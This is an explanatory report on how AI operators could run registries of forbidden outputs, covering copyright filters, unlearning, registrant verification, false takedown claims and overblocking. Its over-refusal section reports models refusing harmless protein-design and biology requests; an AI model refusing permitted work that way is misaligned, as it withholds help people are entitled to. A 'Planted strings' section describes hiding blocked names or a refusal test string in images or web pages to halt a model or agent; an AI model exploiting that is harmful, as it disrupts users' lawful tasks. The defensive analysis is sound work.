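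Three of the four unlearning methods had the highest win rates, but unlearning also reduced the model's score on facts, including facts from articles that were not on the blocklist, by about 30 to 60%. On a test of general conversation, its score fell from 4.7 out of 10 to between 1.5 and 3.3. These losses were partly due to Wei and colleagues accepting any setting that preserved at least 40% of the original score on facts. Finding good settings took about 30 hours of processor time per method, which would be impractical for an operator that gets new requests every day.

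The standing instruction's apparent status as the best compromise in the table doesn't hold up well. When the researchers put news articles into the prompt, the instruction beat MemFree on the smaller model, 59.1% to 45.7%, but lost on the larger one, 28.4% to 62.8%. They describe the two models as behaving similarly, but an operator who relied on the smaller model's results would have chosen the wrong method for the larger one.

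Averages can also hide the rare long copy that leads to a lawsuit. In *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the longest copied passage instead. They fine-tuned a newer Llama model on 28,000 New York Times articles. Without protection, the longest match between an answer and the article it was continuing was 542 characters. A standing instruction left it at 542, while MemFree cut it to 73.

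Their own system, BloomScrub, cut it to 54. BloomScrub puts every 25-character sequence from the listed articles into a Bloom filter and ignores capitals, punctuation and spacing, so an extra space no longer hides a match. It joins neighbouring matches into a single quote. If the quote is too long, a model rewrites the answer and the system checks it again. This reduced the share of answers containing a quote of more than 100 characters from the listed articles from around 20% to almost none, and the model's score on facts hardly changed. Quotes of more than 50 characters remained in 10.9% of answers, but the system could remove these too by refusing to answer whenever rewriting failed.

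The refusals allow Zhang and colleagues to call the result certified. But the guarantee covers only verbatim quotes from listed works, and a strict limit can catch text that nobody would want to block. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" has 62 characters and appeared in one of the news collections, so under a 50-character limit no answer could include the church's full name.

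Sequence filters did even better in a more recent test. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) ran MemFree on a model that had memorised protected passages. The share of the passages' words that the model reproduced in nearly verbatim runs of at least 20 words fell from 42% to 2%. The filter did not interfere with any of 850 ordinary prompts, but the error rate could still be about one in 280, which would affect many people on a popular service.

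These results are compatible with MemFree's poor showing in the 2024 comparison because the two studies measured different things. A filter can break up long copies and still leave a text that any reader would recognise, and the 2024 win rate penalised this. Zhang and colleagues also found that MemFree's answers were only slightly further from the originals than unfiltered answers were. *SCOPE* (2025) likewise lists paraphrases and minor edits as the method's weakness. So a sequence filter is a good way to apply an entry for a song or an article if the registrant wants to stop long quotations, but it isn't enough if they also object to close imitations.

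### Works that nobody has registered

A blocklist also can't protect a work that isn't on it. Some researchers therefore want to limit copying without a list, using a second model that wasn't trained on protected works. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) blends a strong model with a safe one trained only on openly licensed text, and limits how far each token can depart from what the safe model would have written. The limits add up to a budget, K, for the whole answer.

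Vijayavallabh worked out that if the safe model would produce a passage with probability e^(−S), this budget's guarantee places no limit on the chance of that passage appearing once K is at least S. The method's developers set K to 600 for an answer of 200 tokens, while S was about 205 for a typical protected passage. The guarantee covered none of the 758 passages he tested. The method still worked fairly well in practice, since a single request to a model that had memorised the passages recovered only about 1% of their text.

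He proposes having the safe model write 64 complete drafts and choosing the best one. This makes no output more than 64 times as likely as it would be in a single draft, so long copies remain extremely unlikely if the safe model hasn't seen the work. In his tests, the method produced no near-verbatim copy of any of 100 passages. But it took about 22 times as much computation as Anchored Decoding on a busy server, and the answer can't be better than the safe model's best draft. The largest safe model that passed his checks has 7 billion parameters and is far weaker than the leading chatbots, so an operator that wants to keep offering a leading model still needs a list.

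### Tests on cartoon and film characters

Characters are harder to describe in an entry than texts, because a model can draw Batman in endless poses without copying any one picture. He, Huang and colleagues tested 50 characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, on several image models and one video model in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024). They used another AI model, GPT-4V, to judge whether each picture showed the character, and its judgments were right 82.5% of the time. They also measured whether each picture still showed roughly what the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse when the user asked for Mickey Mouse.

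The image model Playground v2.5 produced about 30 of the 50 characters when the prompt named them, and about 24 when the prompt gave a 60-word description without the name. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Nintendo's Mario. A check for names in the prompt would therefore miss many of these pictures, including ones that users never meant to ask for.

The researchers then tried two ways to prevent this. One was prompt rewriting, which OpenAI used in its image generator DALL·E 3. A language model replaces the user's request with a longer and supposedly more generic one. This cut the number of characters generated from 30 to 14. It often failed because the new prompt still described the character. The rewritten request for Mario, for example, asked for a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls.

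The other was a negative prompt, a list of things the image model should avoid. Listing the phrase "copyrighted character" left the count at 30. Listing the character's name and ten words associated with it reduced the count to 21, and to about 4 when combined with prompt rewriting. The pictures still matched the users' general requests at least as well as before. The same combination left two to five characters on the other image models, but 11 on the video model.

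An entry for a character should therefore contain its name and distinctive features, which a studio could easily supply. But to apply the right entry, the operator also has to work out which character a prompt is likely to produce. He et al. assumed the operator could do this and only sketched two ways to do it. Identifying the character is manageable with 50 famous ones, but could be the hardest part with a million obscure ones.

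The study's models date from 2023 and 2024, so the counts don't describe today's image generators. The counts also depend on a detector that made a fair number of mistakes, although the researchers argue that these mistakes don't affect the ranking of the methods. The finding most likely to last is that a general instruction to avoid copyrighted characters did nothing, while a specific entry helped considerably.

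### Choosing a rule for a request

Operators can combine these techniques, for instance by checking an answer for copied sequences and then running a classifier on it. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of request.

| What the registrant wants | What the registrant supplies | Suitable rule | What it may miss | What it may wrongly block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never write this name | The name and its usual spellings | Exact string | Unlisted spellings | Other people with the same name |
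| Stop making this false claim about me | The claim and evidence against it | Classifier for the claim | Insinuations | Reports that the claim is false |
| Stop reciting this song or article | The full text | Overlapping word sequences, then rewriting or refusal | Paraphrases and translations | Stock phrases, long names, lawful quotations |
| Stop closely paraphrasing this book | The full text | Embedding similarity | Short borrowings in a long answer | Independent works on the same subject |
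| Stop reproducing this photograph | The image file | Image fingerprint | A new picture of the same scene | Pictures with a similar layout |
| Stop drawing this character | Its name, pictures and typical features | Prompt rewriting and a negative prompt, with a classifier on the output | Unusual versions of the character | Parodies and generic lookalikes |
| Stop explaining this dangerous subject | A description and labelled examples | Classifier, with a standing instruction | Unfamiliar phrasing | School chemistry, history and news |
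| Remove this work from the model itself | The full text | Retraining, or unlearning if some damage is acceptable | Copies that arrive through web search | Facts learned from similar works |

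## Checking registrants and deterring false claims

A filter enforces an entry whether or not the claim behind it is true, so someone has to check the claim before the entry goes live. The operator, or whoever keeps the registry, needs to know who the registrant is, whether they have a right to the thing they want to block, and whether that right covers the output. For example, a man who proves that he is a composer may not own the song he registers, and a novelist who owns her book generally can't stop a chatbot from quoting two sentences of it in a review.

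Some bad requests are errors. YouTube describes a news channel that registered NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up claiming everyone else's videos of it, including NASA's own. Other requests overclaim by stretching a right that does exist, as when a company tries to remove a critical video because it contains excerpts from the company's advertisement. Some come from impersonators posing as the owner, and others from people trying to silence a critic or a rival, sometimes by backdating their own material so that they seem to have made it first. An error usually ends when someone points it out, but an impersonator may come back under another name. Silencing is the hardest to catch by checking documents, because the person doing it may really own the copyright.

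### How YouTube decides who can register

YouTube's Content ID is the main precedent for a large list that outsiders write. YouTube restricts access to Content ID and offers everyone else weaker tools. The user numbers below are for 2025 and come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The abuse rates come from YouTube's report on the second half of 2023.

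| Tool | Who can use it | Rights holders who used it | Removal requests that YouTube judged abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | Any copyright owner | 295,531 | 6.17% |
| Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies for the owner to review | Mainly people who have already made a valid removal request | 173,338 | 0.96% |
| Content ID | Approved owners of large catalogues that others often repost | 4,454, out of 7,626 with access | Not measured this way |

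In 2025 YouTube still judged more than 6% of webform requests to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. It gives this as a reason for restricting Content ID, since one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, while a bad webform request removes only a few. The comparison probably understates abuse of the restricted tools, because it counts only the abuse that YouTube recognised and most Content ID claims are made without human review.

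When approved owners upload a song as a reference file, they also state which rights they hold, in which countries, and whether YouTube should block matching videos, hand over the advertising revenue, or just track them. Each match becomes a claim, and YouTube automatically applies the owner's choice. In 2025, owners took the revenue in more than 90% of claims. A claim usually affects only the video, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, while a formal removal request can also put a strike on the uploader's channel.

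YouTube mostly relies on what copyright owners tell it. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) notes that YouTube doesn't ask when a copyright expires, so owners have to remember to update their records. Afterwards, a dedicated team looks for suspicious reference files and asks their owners to correct or defend them. If an owner doesn't answer, the team removes the file, which releases every claim based on it.

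### Why a low dispute rate doesn't measure accuracy

Content ID made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, which was 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time.

The 0.51% excludes wrong claims that uploaders don't dispute, so it isn't the error rate. An uploader whose video earns a few dollars has little reason to dispute a wrong claim, and taking the dispute to the end risks a strike. Others won't know that the music is in the public domain. Differences between dispute rates are also hard to interpret. In 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims that rights holders made by hand and 0.54% of the automated ones. People may make more mistakes than the software,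 or they may handle the more debatable cases.

Dispute outcomes aren't a reliable measure of false claims either. The claimant decides the first round, and the uploader wins automatically if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days. In a small study that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, 21 of 29 disputes ended this way. A claimant may stay silent because the claim was false or because defending it wasn't worth the trouble. The disputes that uploaders won amount to about 0.35% of all claims, but the true error rate could be much higher.

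Arnórsson and colleagues measured accuracy more directly, though their paper is still a preliminary draft. They uploaded recordings whose legal status they already knew, as private videos. These included 790 videos of classical pieces that were out of copyright, in freely licensed recordings that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. The system claimed 359 of them, or 45%. About 93% of the claims named the right composition, but the system consistently attributed the performance to the wrong recording. One claimant, named in almost a fifth of the claims, had listed a piece by Haydn as a work by Bartók.

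When the researchers uploaded 4,000 modern commercial recordings, 97.9% of the resulting Content ID claims named the right work. Old classical music is a difficult case because many musicians have recorded the same pieces, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to Content ID claims in general.

They also tested whether claims were limited to countries where the work was still in copyright. Shostakovich's first symphony, for example, is in the public domain in the United States but will stay in copyright in the EU until 2045. Of the claims on compositions like this, 49% still covered the United States. The claimants may well have had a genuine right, but they applied it in a country where it had ended. The researchers think owners choose countries for a composer's whole catalogue without checking each piece.

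An AI operator that copied Content ID would get less warning of such mistakes than YouTube does. YouTube tells uploaders about claims on their videos, and they can see what they stand to lose. A chatbot user who gets a refusal often can't tell that an entry caused it, let alone who added the entry.

### A fraud with forged papers

Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up a company, MediaMuv, to collect other people's royalties. They looked for Latin music that wasn't yet earning money on YouTube and claimed it as their own. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, reports in *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023) that they falsely claimed more than 50,000 songs and received about $23.4 million, or roughly $470 a song.

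MediaMuv had no direct access to Content ID and worked through a trusted company that did, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam* reports that the two men used forged documents to persuade both YouTube and the intermediary that they owned the music. The matching software could recognise a song perfectly and still send the money to the wrong people.

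The fraud went on for almost four years. Artists who had never collected anything from YouTube would not have seen their income drop. In 2023 a federal court sentenced Teran to 70 months in prison and Batista to 46. Roughly 800 artists came forward, and the men agreed to pay them about $3.4 million, a seventh of what they had taken. They also forfeited cash, cars and real estate.

Operators don't pay royalties for entries on a forbidden-output list, so nobody could repeat this royalty fraud by adding songs to one. That could change if operators start paying registered owners when a model produces their songs. Until then, a false filer gains only by stopping the model from producing something they dislike.

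### How many takedown notices are bad

Takedown notices offer the same reward. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests in Lumen, a public archive of such notices. Most of the requests concerned Google's web search. The sample contained about 1,800 requests from a six-month period in 2013, according to a summary of Karaganis and Urban (2015), *The rise of the robo notice*. The lead researchers and a team of graduate law students reviewed the sampled requests by hand.

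All the requests appeared to come from automated systems, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about 4% of requests, the targeted material didn't match the work the sender named, which would mean about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the copy clearly enough. About 7% raised a question of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism. Some senders were still targeting websites that had shut down.

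Human senders did no better. In a separate sample of notices about Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70% raised serious questions. One person sent 53% of the notices in that sample, all of them probably invalid. Without that person's notices, the questionable share falls to about 36%.

"Questionable" is a weaker word than "false", since a reviewer can see that a notice names the wrong film but often can't tell who owns the film. Google also helped fund the study, though it had no control over the methods or results. The notices are 13 years old, so the exact percentages may no longer hold, but plenty of newer evidence shows that bad notices are common. Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Many were for pages that Google had never indexed, so they were a nuisance to Google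 but didn't remove anything from its results.

Deliberate fraud does more damage. In its *Complaint* (2023), Google accused two men of opening at least 65 accounts and submitting thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. The men appeared to be connected with T-shirt websites and to want competing sellers removed from Google's search results. Neither came to court, and Google won by default in September 2024. TorrentFreak reported in *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* that the court ordered them to stop sending false notices and opening accounts. They paid no damages because Google hadn't asked for any money.

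### Why the American penalty seldom works

Under section 512(f) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement in a notice is liable for the resulting damages, including legal costs. The act dates from 1998, but no court awarded damages under this section until March 2015, according to a legal note on JD Supra.

The main obstacle is the word "knowingly". Following a case called Rossi, courts generally ask whether the sender actually believed the claim, not whether the belief was reasonable. A later case, Lenz, required senders to consider fair use before sending a notice, but they don't have to consider it thoroughly.

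A dispute in Waltham, Massachusetts, shows how little checking a court may require before someone sends a takedown notice. In September 2023 the town's public-access television station sent YouTube notices against 15 videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists who had posted clips of the station's recordings of council meetings. YouTube removed the clips and temporarily disabled the channel, days before a local election. The station employee responsible had read an email about fair use, watched a YouTube video on the subject, and left out the clips he thought might qualify. Goldman reports in *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* that the court ruled this sufficient in August 2026. The judge considered it irrelevant whether the station wanted to censor its critics. EFF, the digital rights group that represents Channel 781, plans to appeal.

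The sender also holds most of the evidence about what they believed, and many cases fail before the victim can demand it. One YouTuber obtained this evidence and reached a trial in 2025, where the judge called the case close but ruled against her. *In 512(f), the "F" Stands for "Futility"* (2025), by the law professor Eric Goldman, concludes that almost nobody can win while the Rossi standard remains.

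Suing can cost more than it recovers, even for someone with a good case. Goldman's *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!* describes a rare victory in which the targeted business sold about eight sets of stickers a day at an average profit of $8.46. A month of lost sales would cost it about $2,100, which wouldn't pay for much of a federal lawsuit. Losing can cost far more. Goldman's *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* describes a dispute in which a court ordered the company that had sued over takedown notices to pay $27,000 in legal fees on a related claim.

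Urban and colleagues would make senders swear, under penalty of perjury, that their claims are accurate. They would also make damages larger and easier for victims to recover. These changes would make careless companies check their claims more carefully, but could also frighten off a photographer who has a good claim and no lawyer to confirm it.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a false entry is worth $2,000 to the person who files it, perhaps because it hides a rival's product for a month, and the penalty is $25,000. If p is the chance of having to pay, the average cost of filing is 25,000p. Filing stops being profitable when

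25,000p ≥ 2,000, or p ≥ 0.08

so deterrence needs at least an 8% chance of a penalty. This assumes that the filer keeps the $2,000 either way and cares only about the average result. If the filer also has to give back the $2,000, the necessary chance falls to 2,000/27,000, or about 7.4%.

The chance that a false registrant pays may be below 8%, because a victim first has to discover the entry, sue, win and collect the money. If half of the victims discover the entry, a fifth of those sue, and a quarter of those win and collect, p is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2.5%. The average penalty is then $625, and a false entry still makes an average profit of $1,375. The penalty would have to be $80,000 to deter it.

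Those three fractions are invented, but the record of section 512(f) gives little reason to think the real ones are better. A fixed penalty, such as the NO FAKES bill would impose for false notices, spares victims from proving their losses, but it doesn't help them find out about the entry. A larger penalty also has little effect on someone who has no money or lives outside the court's jurisdiction. An operator can do more by making false entries harder to file and less valuable.

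### What each safeguard costs an honest registrant

For most people, identity checks are the least burdensome safeguard, requiring a few minutes and some privacy. They make a penalty for a false claim more likely because a victim or prosecutor knows whom to pursue, but they don't prove ownership. The Human Consent Registry already uses them. The burden is much greater for someone without official papers, an artist who works under a secret pseudonym, or a person hiding from a violent former partner. A union or collecting society could vouch for such people, but someone would then have to check the intermediary's work too, as the MediaMuv fraud showed.

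A deposit solves the problem of collecting a penalty, because the operator already has the money. But if the filer keeps the gain, a deposit below $2,000 can't deter a $2,000 fraud on its own, even if the operator catches every case. If the chance of being caught were 8%, the deposit would have to be $25,000, which would exclude nearly every honest individual. Deposits make more sense for bulk registration. If an operator accepted ten entries free and required a refundable $100 for each additional one, an independent songwriter might pay nothing, while registering MediaMuv's 50,000 songs would tie up about $5 million. Fraudsters would try to split their claims between accounts, so the operator would have to limit each verified identity to one free allowance.

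Graded access limits the damage a newcomer can do, but YouTube's version favours large companies. Arnórsson and colleagues found that Content ID claimed about 94% of the major labels' recordings and 57% of those from independent labels. Some independents may have chosen not to take part. Others can get in only through intermediaries, which typically charge a fee or take a share of the revenue. The researchers suggest giving small owners the tools to find copies, but requiring stronger verification before anyone can block those copies or earn money from them.

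An operator could set its evidence requirements by the breadth of the entry instead of the size of the registrant. Any songwriter with a verified identity and basic evidence of ownership could block long verbatim copies of her lyrics, because a mistaken entry would withhold relatively little. An entry covering paraphrases, a character or accusations against a company would need better evidence, whoever requested it. This seems fairer than YouTube's system, although the operator would have to pay people to examine the broader requests.

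A delay before activation gives the operator time to check an entry, and makes a false one less useful to someone who wants to hide criticism before an election. It most hurts registrants with urgent claims, largely regardless of their wealth. A man accused of murder by a chatbot can't reasonably wait a month. For a narrow entry against a serious accusation, the operator could start blocking immediately and let the entry lapse if the registrant provides no evidence within two weeks. A short delay is reasonable for all other entries, but it works best if someone with a reason to object can see the request.

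Suspending repeat abusers doesn't burden honest registrants unless the operator mistakes them for abusers. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools. Judging by the 65 accounts in Google's lawsuit, a determined abuser can easily open more, so suspension has to apply to a verified person or company.

The operator also has to separate abuse from ignorance. In late 2023 YouTube rejected 6.48% of webform requests as invalid, slightly more than it rejected as abusive. The invalid requests included complaints that weren't about copyright and requests missing necessary information. People who can't afford a lawyer are more likely to make such mistakes, and an operator that suspended them would lose some good claims. Forged evidence should be enough for a suspension, as should repeating a claim after someone has shown it is wrong.

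Even together, these safeguards might not have stopped the notices against Channel 781. The television station used its real name, owned the recordings and had no need to forge anything. Someone would have had to look at the clips and ask whether the station's copyright allowed it to have them removed.

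## Limiting how much lawful output is blocked

Even when a registrant is honest and has proved their claim well, their entry can cause a filter to block thousands of unrelated answers. This is called overblocking, the withholding of lawful output that an entry wasn't meant to cover. On a popular service, even a very accurate filter does this, because almost everything it checks is harmless.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

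Suppose a chatbot produces 100 million outputs a day, and 100 of them recite a registered song. The filter catches 95% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.01% of everything else, or one output in 10,000. Each day it blocks 95 outputs correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so the share of its blocks that are right is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

The operator could truthfully say that the filter lets 99.99% of lawful output through, even though 99% of its blocks are mistakes. Catching more copies would barely help, since even if the filter caught all 100, only 1% of its blocks would be correct. For half its blocks to be correct, it would have to flag no more than about one lawful output in a million, a hundredth of its current rate.

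A longer list makes this worse. Suppose the operator accepts 10,000 entries, each of which wrongly matches one output in ten million. A single entry blocks only ten harmless outputs a day, so its registrant could fairly call it precise. But if the entries' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks a given output is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.1%

or 100,000 outputs a day. With a million entries, it would be about 9.5% of everything the chatbot writes. The real total would be lower if many entries matched the same outputs, for instance because dozens of songwriters had registered the same stock phrase. Still, an operator that approves entries one at a time could accept a million precise ones and end up with a very poor service. It needs a limit on wrongful blocks for the whole list.

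Small tests can't reliably detect rare errors. If a tester finds no mistakes in n outputs, a standard rule of thumb is that the true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a filter's error rate is below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 outputs without a mistake.

### Names that many people share

The wording of an entry can matter more than the accuracy of the software. Suppose a chatbot writes the name Anna Keller 20,000 times a month. Hundreds of people have that name, and 50 of the answers falsely accuse one of them, a dentist, of insurance fraud. She asks the operator to stop this.

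If the operator blocks the name Anna Keller, it stops all 50 accusations but also 19,950 other answers, so only 0.25% of the blocks are correct. Other people named Anna Keller can't get help with a CV, and the dentist's patients can't find out when her surgery opens.

The operator could instead block the allegation. A classifier would read only answers that contain the name, and check whether they accuse a dentist called Anna Keller of fraud. If it catches 90% of the accusations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other answers, it blocks 45 accusations and about 100 harmless answers:

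| Entry | Accusations blocked | Accusations missed | Other answers blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name | 50 | 0 | 19,950 | 0.25% |
| The allegation | 45 | 5 | about 100 | about 31% |

The narrower entry lets five accusations through each month, which matters a lot to the dentist. The operator could reduce that number by accepting more wrongful blocks. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the other answers, it would block about 1,000 of them, a twentieth of what the name filter blocks. The name filter is defensible for a few days while someone builds the classifier, but OpenAI left its own name filter in place for well over a year.

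### Lawful uses of the same words

A filter can also identify a song correctly and still block a lawful use of it. A critic has to quote a lyric to explain why it is clumsy, and a parody has to resemble its target. A news report that a court cleared the dentist of fraud has to mention fraud. Better matching doesn't solve this problem, because the lawful and unlawful versions may contain the same words or the same face.

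The prompt sometimes helps show whether an output is lawful. If a user asks for help with a review and the answer quotes two lines of a song, the quotation is probably lawful. A filter that reads only the answer has less evidence of this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter at Anthropic that reads the answer together with the prompt. They built it to catch disguised requests about weapons, but the same design might help a copyright filter recognise a review.

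Users can lie about their purpose, though, and those who explain it honestly may be refused more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. The models refused harmless questions about criminal law more often when the prompt stated a legal authority for asking. The paper also cites other researchers' finding that explicit authorisation increased refusals in cybersecurity.

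### The EU's rule for upload filters

The most relevant precedent is Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It makes services that share users' uploads, such as YouTube, liable for unlicensed works unless they make their best efforts to get a licence and to keep out specific works that the owners have identified. To avoid liability, they must also remove a work after a well-supported notice and try to prevent anyone from uploading it again.

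Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the duties to keep copyrighted works off online services. It argued that services could comply only by checking every upload with software, which would block lawful material before anyone had seen it. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court agreed that the duties in practice required filtering, at least on large services. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. The Court also held that this requirement restricted freedom of expression and that the EU's lawmakers were responsible for the restriction.

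The Court upheld the article anyway because of its safeguards. The most important is in the directive's wording, which requires services only to make their best efforts to block infringing works but requires that lawful uploads stay available. These include uploads that use a work for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody or pastiche. The Court repeated its earlier view that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content".

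The Court also held that the law can't require a service to block material if the service would have to assess independently whether the material is unlawful. An owner's notice has to contain enough information to show that the material is illegal "without a detailed legal examination". This favours filters for long, nearly exact copies. A classifier that treats a parody like the original would probably fail the same test.

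But the judgment doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. The filter in the first example lets through 99.99% of lawful output, but 99% of what it blocks is lawful, so each side in a lawsuit would cite the figure that supported its case. EFF argues that the legal risk will lead platforms to rely on error-prone filters despite the safeguards.

Article 17 covers services that store and share what users upload, so it probably doesn't apply to a chatbot's own answers. An operator can generally refuse to write a lawful parody for any reason. The precedent would matter more if a law or a court required operators to filter, because the right to freedom of expression that Poland relied on includes the freedom to receive information. If a legislature copied Article 17's blocking duty without its safeguards, it would be copying a duty that the Court was unwilling to uphold on its own.

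### Planted strings

People can also use an entry to stop a model from working. While the name David Mayer still ended ChatGPT conversations, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put the name in barely legible type inside a picture of a maths equation. According to Ars Technica, ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have understood why. A website's owner could have added the name to a page to prevent ChatGPT from reading that page.

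A similar problem arose with a string that Anthropic published so that developers could test how their software handles a refusal. The string makes Anthropic's model Claude stop. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on a blog run by an AI agent, someone put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and every scheduled session that fetched the page ended. The attacker needed only a Wikipedia account. Frichette, on the website Hacking the Cloud, explains that the refusals could continue until someone cleared the model's context, the text it was working from. His page is now kept only for historical interest, so the technique may no longer work.

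Anyone who discovers an entry could use it to block lawful output. A landlord could hide a listed name in tiny white type in a lease, and a tenant's chatbot would stop before explaining the penalty clause. A dishonest registrant could do this without planting any text, by claiming that a sentence at the bottom of every page of a newspaper's website comes from their poem. Chatbots might then be unable to process any of the newspaper's articles.

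The operator can prevent much of this by checking only the model's own answer, since a summary of the lease would not normally repeat the hidden name. If the answer contains a match, the software can leave out that passage and continue, because ending the whole conversation would let the attacker cause the most disruption with the least effort.

### How often current systems refuse harmless requests

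Most recent measurements concern safety rules, not names or songs. When a model refuses a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to kill a python process. The question is about stopping a computer program, a routine task, but it looks like a question about killing a snake.

Biology has had some of the highest rates. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set the task stayed the same and the target changed. The harmless version concerned an ordinary human protein, such as a common target for cancer drugs. The second concerned a protein from a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, and the third a toxin or one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. They put each request to 19 models five times in May 2026, and three other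 models judged the answers. They also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests that every model ought to refuse. These are the refusal rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Harmless requests | Toxins and most controlled pathogens | Plainly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
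| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

A model can refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones: Grok 4.20 refused all the plainly harmful requests and only 3% of the harmless ones. But a low rate of wrongful refusal can also mean that a model refuses almost nothing, as with Mistral Large 3. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 21 of the 47 harmless requests that Claude Opus 4.6 had usually answered, yet it caught no more requests about toxins and controlled pathogens, because Opus 4.6 already refused them all.

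The test can't show whether the stricter version was better at resisting people who disguise their requests, which is the usual reason for a wide margin. The percentages also don't describe ordinary traffic, since few users design proteins. The third column is an imperfect measure of success, because those requests came with a legitimate research purpose and some scientists would want an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

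Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separated refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's filter. He collected 5,914 harmless prompts from existing tests and gave each to six models in August 2026. An answer counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The models answered nearly everything in the older tests, so those tests no longer distinguish well between models.

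In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Even when a model's rate is low, a separate filter could still wrongly block many outputs, so an operator that publishes an error rate should give separate figures for the model and the filter.

The rates are much lower on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on live traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of it, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. At 100 million outputs a day, this would be 50,000 flags instead of 380,000. Some would be correct, but probably very few, because people rarely ask for help with such weapons.

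Anthropic accepted far more errors when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, deliberately blocking almost all biology questions and passing them to a less capable model. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions across all subjects. But according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the specialised questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. In July, Anthropic added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

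In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology rule. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's written rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. If the new classifier catches as many dangerous requests as the old one, at least that share of the earlier diversions was unnecessary. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but doesn't give a figure.

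Anthropic's customers gave it a reason to reduce wrongful blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of these interruptions. An outside registrant has no such reason to narrow an entry, because the operator rather than the registrant loses the annoyed customers. The improvement also isn't permanent. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking, although it still expected fewer wrongful blocks than at Fable 5's launch.

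### Ways to reduce wrongful blocks

Narrower wording usually offers the largest improvement for the least harm, as the biology rule and the dentist's entry suggest. The registrant should write most of the narrower wording, because a person who wants to stop an accusation knows exactly what is false and can supply their occupation and town so that the classifier can tell them from others with the same name. Anyone who asks to block a whole name or subject should have to explain why nothing narrower would work.

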